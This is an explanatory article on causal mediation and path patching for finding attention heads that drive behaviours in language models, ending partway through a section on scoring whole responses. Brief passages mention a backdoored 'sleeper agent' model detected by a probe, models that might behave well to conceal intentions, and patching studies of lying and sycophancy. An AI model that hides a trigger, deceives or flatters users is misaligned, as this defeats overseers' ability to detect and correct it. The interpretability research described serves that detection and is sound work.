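# Causal mediation and path patching: finding the attention heads behind a behaviour in large instruction-tuned language models

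## Attention heads, instruction tuning and what localising a behaviour means

Causal mediation analysis and path patching are related methods for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. Researchers run the model on a prompt, replace part of its internal activity with activity recorded on a different prompt, and measure how much the output changes. If replacing the activity of one small part changes the output a lot, that part carries something the behaviour depends on. Researchers mostly apply these methods to attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations.

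### How a transformer picks the next token

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately.

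Each head and MLP takes the vector at a position as input and adds its output to that vector rather than overwriting it. This running sum is called the residual stream. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream at any depth as the token's starting vector plus the output of every head and MLP so far. Patching relies on this structure. Because a head's contribution is a separate term in the sum, a researcher can replace it with another, and everything downstream then computes from the altered sum.

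A head has to settle where to read and what to copy. At every position it multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update position t, it compares the query at t with the key at each position s up to and including t:

score(t, s) = query(t) · key(s) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, and an output matrix O maps the average back to the width of the residual stream:

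output(t) = O × Σ weight(t, s) value(s)

An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its values and output matrix determine what it outputs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) that some heads in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, attend to a name earlier in the sentence and make that name more likely as the next word.

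Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and the model makes its prediction from the last position after the last layer. Any information it uses from earlier in the prompt must therefore reach that position through attention heads. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes two routes. The last position can attend directly to the earlier text, at any layer, or it can attend to positions in between that already carry the information.

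At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the last position's residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Only differences between logits affect the relative probabilities, and a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. Just before the unembedding, the model rescales the residual stream by its overall size. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, point out that if this scaling factor stays fixed, the logits are a sum with a term for each head and each MLP. Each head therefore contributes to the logits directly, in addition to any influence it has through later components.

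GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, while Meta's Llama 3 70B has 5,120, based on the specifications in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has the same layout as Llama 3 70B, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). Chinchilla, the Google DeepMind model that Lieberum and colleagues studied, also has this layout. The number of connections between heads grows faster than the number of heads, because any head can feed any head in a later layer.

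| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | Pairs of heads in different layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 9,504 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 507,904 |
| Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Chinchilla 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 12,943,360 |

To save memory, Llama 3 70B computes only 8 sets of keys and values per layer for its 64 attention heads, so eight heads share each set. A researcher can still swap one head's query or output alone, but swapping a key or value affects all eight heads that share it.

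### From base model to chat model

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A base model may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. Post-training covers everything developers do after pretraining to turn a base model into an instruction-tuned one.

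Instruction tuning uses a chat template, which wraps each message in special tokens that name the speaker (system, user or assistant) and show where the message starts and ends. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Several tokens that the user never typed therefore lie between the last word of a question and the first word of the answer. These tokens matter in a patching experiment because the model may gather the information it needs at their positions. They also complicate comparisons between a base model and its chat version, because the researcher must either give the base model markers it was not trained to use or give the two models different prompts.

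The training itself usually combines several methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model example conversations and trains it to predict the assistant's replies. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that the user's words do not count towards the loss.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's rankings of alternative answers. A separate reward model learns to predict those rankings, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.
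- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers too, but trains the language model on them directly, with no reward model in the loop.
- Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the learned judge with a program, such as a unit test for code or an exact match for a mathematical result.

Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why* that fine-tuning on examples teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and checkable rewards teach judgment. In practice, developers combine these methods. For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of post-training. In each round it sampled typically 10 to 30 answers per prompt, kept the one its reward model scored highest for supervised fine-tuning, and then applied DPO. It also tried PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm most associated with RLHF, and found that DPO needed less compute and performed better. Chat models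 can therefore have quite different training histories, and a result about the attention heads of one need not carry over to another.

### What it means to localise a behaviour

Localising a behaviour to attention heads means finding a small set of heads where changing their activity changes the behaviour, while changing other heads has little effect. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patched heads one at a time and found that most had little or no effect on the model's answer, while a handful in the middle layers had a large one. It then ranked the heads by effect and patched the top ones together. A handful recovered most of the change in behaviour, while the same number of randomly chosen heads produced almost none. The random comparison is needed because disrupting enough heads will change any model's behaviour.

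Researchers want such lists for explanation, monitoring and correction. Someone who knows which parts of a model produce a behaviour can study what those parts compute, and may be able to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs. Lieberum and colleagues hope that a view of a model's internal reasoning could expose a model that behaves well in order to conceal its intentions, which watching its outputs could not reliably do. If twenty heads out of five thousand produce a fault, developers might correct it by adjusting only those twenty.

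Researchers who know which heads to intervene on are still far from knowing how the behaviour works. Barez and colleagues warn that large models often hold the same information in many components at once, and that a head with a strong effect may account for only a small part of the mechanism. Researchers who want a fuller account look for a circuit, which is a set of connected components that together carry out the behaviour.

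### Reading information versus using it

Researchers can also search for relevant heads with probes, which take less computation than patching. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to predict some property of the input. Suppose researchers record one head's output on a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, and train a probe that tells them apart with 95% accuracy on new statements. This shows that the head's output contains information that helps separate true statements from false ones, but the model may not rely on that head to judge truth.

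Recovering information from a component with a probe does not yet show that the component influences the model's behaviour. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a small network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units. Unit A computes i + j, unit B computes i + j + k, and unit C computes k. The output copies B and ignores A and C. A probe on A recovers i + j perfectly, even though A has no influence on the output.

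Swapping in values from another input shows which unit the output depends on. When the network receives the numbers 2, 3 and 4, A holds 5, B holds 9 and the output is 9. Replacing A's value with 7, which it would hold for the numbers 6, 1 and 4, leaves the output at 9. Replacing B's value with 11, which it would hold for those same numbers, changes the output to 11. The probe cannot distinguish A's role from B's because it measures only what a unit contains. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general problem as a disconnect between the probe and the model under study, since a probe can show that an internal state correlates with a property but not whether the property plays any part in the model's predictions.

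Real models show a similar gap. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where the person leaving is John although Mary is nearer to the verb. A probe trained on the internal states of Qwen3-14B Instruct identified the right person in all 24 sentences of this type, while the model itself chose the right one of two paraphrases for 14 of them. On sentences like "John told Mary to leave", where the nearer name is correct, the model got 23 of 24 right. The samples are small, and the probe's score comes from whichever layer and combination of positions worked best, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. The direction of the gap is better supported, because the best probe outscored the model's own answers in all seven models tested, averaged over both sentence types.

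Probes are still useful for detection. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in its prompt. A simple linear detector on the residual stream picked out the triggered prompts almost perfectly. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the model itself uses the direction the detector reads, but it does matter for explaining or correcting the model's behaviour. Someone who edits unit A in the little network to change its output, for example, will not succeed.

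For those purposes, researchers have to intervene on the model and measure how much its output changes. The size of this change, called an indirect effect, is the basic measurement of the methods described here. When intervening on a head changes nothing, the result is ambiguous, because the head may be irrelevant or other heads may be supplying the same information.

### Size, post-training and kind of behaviour

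Wang and colleagues developed path patching on GPT-2 small, a base model with 144 heads, using sentences that a single name completes. These conditions were very favourable because the right and wrong answers are each a single token, and changing the names produces a matched prompt that removes the behaviour but keeps the grammar. People now most want to examine lying, refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear) in large chat models, which raises the question of whether the methods still work there.

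If these methods fail, there are at least three possible reasons. The obvious one is size, since a model with 5,120 heads takes far more compute to search and has more room for several heads to do the same job. The second is post-training, which adds the chat template and may change how the model turns what it represents into an answer. The third is the kind of behaviour. A refusal can open with any of a dozen phrases, a lie may take a paragraph, and it is hard to write two prompts that differ only in whether the model has a reason to deceive.

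A study of refusal in a 70-billion-parameter chat model differs from the GPT-2 work in model size, instruction tuning and answer length, so a disappointing result could be due to any of these differences. Comparisons that change fewer things are more informative. Lieberum and colleagues also studied a 70-billion-parameter model, but it was only pretrained and its answer was a single letter from A to D, so their study is mostly a test of size.

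Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes what a base model's heads do. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches format and style. If so, heads found in a base model should do much the same thing in its chat version. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, thinks the hypothesis is wrong, and increasingly so as developers devote more of their compute to reinforcement learning. Base models trained that way on mathematics problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning, and then score higher on a wide range of reasoning tests.

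Laubrock compared six base models with post-trained versions of the same size and found that the effect of post-training depended on the task. When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training on average made their answers worse at telling the two apart. When they judged whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong, even though a probe could read the truth from those base models' internal states almost without error. A patching result for one behaviour in a chat model is therefore weak evidence about other behaviours.

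## Indirect effects: what replacing one head's output measures

Epidemiologists and statisticians worked out how to split an effect into direct and indirect parts well before anyone tried it on a language model. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked when a study can separate an exposure's direct effect on disease from its effect through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, then gave definitions that hold even when the causes combine nonlinearly. Patching experiments on attention heads follow these definitions closely.

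### Treatment, mediator and outcome

In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients headaches, those patients take aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug is the treatment, recovery is the outcome, and aspirin intake is the mediator, meaning a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. The problem is to work out how much of the patients' improvement comes through the aspirin.

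A trial could give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare those who get the drug with those who don't. Pearl calls the difference a controlled direct effect. Its size can depend on the aspirin dose, and it has no indirect counterpart, because no fixed dose of aspirin stops the drug from acting directly on the disease. Pearl therefore defines natural effects, which set the mediator, here the aspirin dose, to the value it would take in each patient with or without the drug. For the natural direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the natural indirect effect, the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take, so any improvement must come from the aspirin.

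In symbols, let a stand for treatment and a′ for no treatment. M(a) is the mediator's value under treatment, and Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome under treatment with the mediator held at its untreated value. When nobody interferes with the mediator, Y(a, M(a)) shortens to Y(a). The three effects are:

total effect = Y(a) − Y(a′)

direct effect = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)

indirect effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

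In a language model, a is the clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and a′ is the corrupted prompt, which lacks the detail that produces it. M is the output of one attention head, and Y is a number that summarises the model's answer, usually a logit difference. Each matched pair of prompts corresponds to one patient in a trial, and researchers average over many pairs. The total effect is how much switching prompts changes Y. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the chosen head, and the direct effect is the part that takes any other route, through other heads, MLPs or along the residual stream.

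"Direct" has a second meaning in this field. A head's direct effect is its effect on the output with no other attention head in between, which path patching can isolate. The indirect effect of a prompt change through a head includes the head's direct effect, plus the effects of any changes the head's new output causes in later heads and MLPs.

### The clean, corrupted and patched runs

Measuring an indirect effect takes three runs of the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates them with the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". The outcome is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome".

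1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the output of every head.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and records the logit difference.
3. In the patched run, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites one head's output with the value saved from the clean run, and records the new logit difference.

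Replacing one head's output affects only downstream components, so earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer keep their values from the corrupted run. The researcher repeats the patched run for each remaining head, for a total of 144 patched runs per prompt pair in GPT-2 small.

Prompt pairs differ in how strongly they move the logit difference, so Zhang and Nanda divide the indirect effect by the total effect:

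score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 1 means that patching the head fully restores the clean answer, and 0 means that it changes nothing. Scores usually fall between these values, but a head whose clean output favours "Rome" gets a negative score. The score becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs give nearly the same logit difference, because the denominator is then close to zero.

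Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The total effect is 3 − (−1) = 4 and the indirect effect is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5 and the head mediates half of the total effect. These numbers would arise if the head added 1 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, while the rest of the model added 2 and 0. There are four ways to combine the head with the rest of the model:

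| | Head's output from the clean prompt | Head's output from the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model on the clean prompt | 3 | 1 |
| Rest of the model on the corrupted prompt | 1 | −1 |

The direct effect is the difference between the two numbers in the right-hand column, which is also 2. The direct and indirect effects sum to the total of 4 only because the two contributions in this example don't interact. Pearl describes a drug that helps a patient only in combination with aspirin, which the patient takes only when on the drug. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the patient recovers on the drug. A head's effect can depend on the rest of the model in the same way.

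### Denoising and noising

Putting a clean value into the corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. The reverse, called noising, puts the head's corrupted value into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. The noising effect is Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)), the difference between the two numbers in the table's top row. In the example it is 3 − 1 = 2, the same as the indirect effect.

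The two experiments often give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that denoising tests whether a component's activity is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. In their example, two components, A and B, feed a third. If the third needs both inputs, denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B still has its corrupted value, but noising A breaks it. If either input is enough, denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A has no effect, because B still has its clean value.

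Denoising can also give a high score to a component that depends on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's saved value already includes the head's effect. For the same reason, the scores of different heads need not add up to 1. If one head passes information to another and no other component matters, patching either head could restore the whole behaviour, giving each a score of 1.

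Researchers use different names for the two quantities. Pearl's natural indirect effect holds the treatment at its reference value, so denoising measures it when the corrupted prompt is the reference. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele follows Robins and Greenland in calling that quantity the pure indirect effect, and uses "natural indirect effect" for what noising measures.

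| Experiment | Formula | Pearl's name | VanderWeele's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect |
| Noising | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | Natural indirect effect of the reverse change, with its sign flipped | Natural indirect effect |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues adopt VanderWeele's names, since noising is now the more common way to measure a component's importance. Two papers can therefore report "the natural indirect effect" of the same head on the same prompts and give different numbers. From here on, "indirect effect" means the denoising quantity, as in Pearl, and "noising effect" means the noising quantity.

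The direct effect plus the noising effect always equals the total effect, because the term Y(a, M(a′)) cancels. The direct effect plus the indirect effect equals the total effect only if the denoising and noising effects are equal.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) published the first large application of causal mediation analysis to language models, a study of gender bias titled *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They worked mainly with five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to about 1.6 billion parameters.

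Vig and colleagues studied attention heads using prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, which fits the stereotype, while "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. They divided the probability of "was screaming" by the probability of "was caring", then changed "she" to "he" and measured the proportional change in this ratio. This change is the total effect, and it averaged 0.25 for GPT-2 small, a 25% increase in the ratio. To measure a head's indirect effect, they kept "she" in the prompt and set the head's activity to what it would have been with "he".

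They replaced each head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence, but not its values. Their experiment therefore tests the effect of where a head attends, whereas patching a head's output also transfers any change in the content it copies.

A few heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small had much larger indirect effects than the rest, and a copy of the model with random weights showed no such pattern. Vig and colleagues then built a group of heads by repeatedly adding the one that most increased the group's joint effect. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six added came from layers 4 and 5. Of the three heads with the largest effects, one attended to the person the stereotype favours, one to the words just after that person, and one to the other person.

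But many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a small group of the most helpful heads is enough to reach the full figure. The number of heads needed grew with the model, to about 8% of the heads in GPT-2 medium (roughly 31 of 384) and 6% in GPT-2 large (roughly 43 of 720). These figures come from sentences on which the bias was fairly clear, because Vig and colleagues dropped those with a negative total effect and then the weakest quarter of the remainder. For GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 0.25 on the 87 sentences they kept and 0.12 on all 160.

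The heads' individual indirect effects nearly added up to the effect of changing all the heads at once, with a difference of between 0.7% and 11.3% across the models. The effects of individual neurons did not add up in a companion experiment, which changed "nurse" to "man" in prompts like "The nurse said that" and measured the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, while changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons reinforce one another, but using a ratio would produce some of this gap even if they did not. For example, ten neurons that each double the ratio have separate effects of 1, which sum to 10, but together they multiply the ratio by 1,024, an effect of 1,023.

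The direct effect and the indirect effect through the heads also nearly summed to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is highly nonlinear. They showed that the sum is exact if a head's denoising and noising effects are equal, a condition they call no interaction. To test this condition, they plotted one effect against the other for every head and sentence. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78, so the two effects agreed well on average but often differed in individual cases.

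Near-additivity may be largely due to the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute it to the small edit, since changing one pronoun barely alters the model's internal activity and so allows little interaction. But when they ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by denoising and again by noising, on a gender-bias task taken from Vig and colleagues, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.60. A head's rank can therefore depend on the direction of patching, even on a task where interaction had seemed slight.

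### What a network makes easier than medicine

In medicine, indirect effects are hard to measure even with a well-run trial. Robins and Greenland showed that a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient receives both the treatment and the control at different times, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. If the treatment and the mediator interact to cause disease, even a trial that randomises both is not enough. Pearl explains the obstacle with the aspirin example. A doctor can learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take on the drug only by giving them the drug, which means they are no longer untreated.

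These problems don't arise in a neural network, because a researcher can run the same model on both prompts, save M(a) exactly, and insert it into the run on a′. Vig and colleagues note that this avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe the same patient under two different treatments at once. Hidden common causes, such as possible differences between patients who choose to take aspirin and those who don't, are not a problem either, because a researcher who overwrites a head's output knows that nothing else changed at that point. Researchers can therefore calculate the indirect effect for one pair of prompts rather than estimate it, and sampling error enters only when they generalise to other prompts.

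With full access to the model, researchers can fill in all four cells of the table for any head and check whether denoising and noising agree. When they disagree, the head is interacting with the rest of the model, and no further run can determine how much of the difference is due to each.

Each mediator needs its own patched run, which limits how many can be tested in practice. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, applied the method to models of 2.8 to 7 billion parameters. They judged it impractical to test every neuron at that size, so they patched the combined output of all the heads in a layer, or a whole MLP, at one position at a time. They traced information about the numbers in a sum to the end of the prompt through attention in the middle layers, but could not tell which heads carried it.

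An indirect effect also depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can identify components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not a component that determines that the answer should be a country. That component produces the same output on both prompts, so its indirect effect is zero even if the model cannot answer without it.

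## Choosing the prompt pairs, the replacement values and the output measure

Which heads researchers find depends on the prompt pair, what they replace a head's output with and how they score the model's answer. The standard early guidance on these choices comes from Zhang and Nanda and from Heimersheim and Nanda, and is based mostly on tasks that a base model completes with one token.

### Two corruptions of the same sentence

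Wang and colleagues studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Zhang and Nanda corrupted such sentences in two ways. They patched every head on 500 sentences and flagged the heads whose effect on the logit difference was at least two standard deviations from the average. In the table, 8.6 means head 6 in layer 8, counting from zero.

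| Corruption | Heads that favour "Mary" | Heads that work against "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| The second "John" becomes "Mary" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| The opening "John and Mary" become two unrelated names | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

Head 9.9 is the only helpful head in both lists. The first corruption keeps both names in the sentence and changes which one is repeated. Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, steer later heads away from the repeated name. Restoring their clean output therefore turns the later heads back towards "Mary".

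The other corruption removes "Mary" from the prompt, so redirecting attention cannot restore the name. Only a head whose saved output already carries "Mary" can restore it, as with the "name movers" 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which copy a name to the end of the sentence. The first experiment alone would miss two of these three name movers, and the second alone would miss every S-inhibition head.

Heimersheim and Nanda list further corruptions of the same kind of sentence, where the clean order of names is John, Mary, John:

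| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name is the answer, and where it stands |
| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is the answer, but not where it stands, since it is still the second name |
| John, Mary, Alice | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Everything involved in the task |

They advise making small changes while looking for heads, because a small change narrows down what each head tracks. They advise making broad changes when checking a finished circuit.

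The same thing happens in larger and newer models. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) gave three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters examples of a pattern, either ABA ("cat dog cat") or ABB ("cat dog dog"), and had them complete a new one. The design comes from *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). One kind of prompt pair changes the rule but keeps the answer, since "cat dog" under ABA and "dog cat" under ABB both continue with "cat". If a head carries the rule, patching it from one prompt into the other makes the model output "dog", which is wrong for both prompts. The other kind of pair keeps the rule and swaps the words.

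Wessel patched the last position with both kinds of pair. With ten examples in the prompt, the five strongest heads for the rule and the five strongest for the word did not overlap in Gemma 2-2B or Llama 3.1-8B, and shared one head in Qwen 3-4B.

Later work also shows that the wording around the changed detail matters. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified the important connections in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 sentences testing subject-verb agreement. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Averaging over many templates, which had been the usual remedy, would blend the two into a circuit that the model may never use as a whole. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task with countless possible phrasings.

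The choice of corruption may matter less for some tasks than for others. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared several ways of corrupting protein sequences for models that detect repeated segments. All of them recovered a shared core of components, and they differed mainly in how many extra components they included. However, protein sequences are very different from chat.

Researchers have responded by standardising their pairs. The MIB benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), fixes the corrupted version of every prompt so that different methods are tested on the same contrast. For multiple-choice questions, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reorders the options, which changes the correct letter but not the question. Such a pair can show how a model selects the letter but not how it retrieves the answer, because both prompts require the same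 knowledge. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) also generates edits that should leave the answer unchanged, to check whether a circuit is robust to superficial changes.

### Zeros, averages and values from another prompt

Researchers can replace a head's output with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with its value on another prompt. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit difference on the clean prompt, 4 on average over the dataset, and 1 on the corrupted prompt. If nothing else changes, zeroing the head lowers the logit difference by 5, inserting the average lowers it by 1, and inserting the corrupted value lowers it by 4. Zeroing removes the head's whole contribution, including the part it would make on almost any text. Inserting the average removes only the part that differs from the head's usual contribution, and inserting the corrupted value removes only the part that differs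 between the two prompts.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend values from another prompt in most situations. Zero is an arbitrary replacement because the later layers were trained with the head's normal output present, so zeroing can push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Averages are slightly better in this respect. Zeros and averages need no second prompt, which helps when nobody can write a good one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the same trade-off and adds that each choice can give a different circuit for the same model and task.

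Another way to avoid writing a corrupted prompt is to add random noise to the vectors of the key words. Meng and colleagues popularised this in a 2022 study of how GPT models recall facts. Zhang and Nanda found that noise disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. On clean sentences, the name movers give the correct name 58% of their attention. After the names are swapped, they attend to the other name in the same way, but after noise they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference after a swap, but only about half after noise. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful on two of three measures, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

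### Measuring the change in the answer

Equal changes inside the model can move the probability of the right answer, the most obvious output measure, by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the right answer's logit raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.7%, one of 30% to 76%, and one of 99% to 99.9%. A head can therefore look important only because the other heads had already brought the answer close to even odds.

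Measuring probability can also miss heads that work against the answer. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of 3% in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 2.2 points, too little for the head to be flagged. The logit difference has no lower bound, and the head was easy to detect with it.

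Logit difference also cancels out the effect of any head that raises both names' logits equally. It is nearly a sum of contributions from the heads, so it measures how much a head helps even when the head doesn't change the answer. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it can rise because the wrong answer has become less likely. In the corrupted run the model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that damages the model makes the two answers more equal, which looks like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately helps distinguish this from a real recovery.

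Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens. With P as the clean distribution and Q as the patched one, it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

It is zero when the two distributions match and grows with any difference between them, helpful or harmful. This suits a researcher who cannot name a right and a wrong token in advance, but it also registers changes unrelated to the behaviour. Wu and colleagues also ran into numerical problems with it.

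The share of answers that flip is a poor measure for ranking heads, though it is the easiest to interpret and often the one people care about. If an answer flips only when the logit difference falls by 3, and three heads each contribute 1, patching any one of them alone does not flip the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda reserve such measures for confirming a finished circuit. They suggest computing several measures, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference when the results conflict.

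That advice has largely held, but later studies choose more carefully which prompts to average over. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores for a circuit tend to come from sentences where switching prompts barely affects the full model. Some researchers, including Vig and colleagues, discard such pairs, and Wessel kept only pairs that the model answers correctly. With this filtering, the results apply only to prompts on which the behaviour is already clear.

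### What chat models make harder

GPT-2 has to produce the missing name as its next token. A chat model may first say "Sure" or repeat the question, so the logits at the end of the prompt mostly reflect how to open a reply. Researchers therefore write the start of the reply themselves, for example "The answer is", so that the next token has to be the answer. Studies of lying in Llama-2-70B-chat similarly measure the behaviour through a one-word verdict, and have to make each word correct equally often.

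A model forced to answer immediately may compute its answer differently than it normally would. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) patched the heads of Gemma-4-26B on visual puzzles and then zeroed the three strongest. Accuracy fell to chance when the model had to answer directly but was 100% when it could reason in writing first, so those heads are necessary for answering immediately but not for solving the puzzles.

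Patching also requires each position in one prompt to match a position in the other. Adding one word shifts every later token, so a head's output at the question mark might overwrite its output at the word before. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) keeps both prompts the same length for this reason, and *CircuitKIT* discards pairs whose lengths differ. Natural instructions to be honest or to deceive rarely have equal lengths, so this rule limits the behaviours researchers can study.

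In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) partly remedy this by labelling stretches of text by their role, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up scores within each stretch, which lets them combine results from sentences of different lengths. Many automatic methods instead add up scores over the whole prompt, so a positive effect at one position can cancel a negative effect at another. For GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, such cancellation replaced 17% of the top 1% of connections, while using a different sample of sentences replaced 4%.

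The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, can also undo careful matching. Many tokenisers store a word together with the space before it, so if the researcher's opening ends in a space, the model can no longer produce the answer in its usual form. A line break from the chat template may also merge with one from the user's message into a single token, which shifts every later token. Wessel excluded words that merge with the separator between items and checked the token count of every prompt, and the same precautions apply to chat templates.

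### Scoring a whole response

Many behaviours have no single answer token. For example, a sycophantic review of a poem may differ from an honest one in every sentence. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) extends the indirect effect to such cases by measuring how a head changes the probabilities of two complete responses.

1. They run an original prompt and a contrasting prompt, which differ in one token, and save the model's response to each.
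2. They run the original prompt again with one head's output taken from the contrasting prompt.
3. They compute how probable each saved response is under the patched model, and compare the two:

score = log P(contrasting response) − log P(original response)

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model doesn't generate text during patching, so nobody has to judge thousands of outputs. The score leaves out the same difference for the unpatched model, but that difference is identical for every head, so omitting it doesn't affect the ranking.

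Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used 50 prompt pairs for each of three tasks. For refusal, a request about planting a flower becomes one about planting a bomb. For sycophancy, a user shares a haiku, says they love it or hate it, and asks for a critique. For style, the system prompt asks for prose or verse. They tested Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-2-13B-DPO and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, all trained with DPO.

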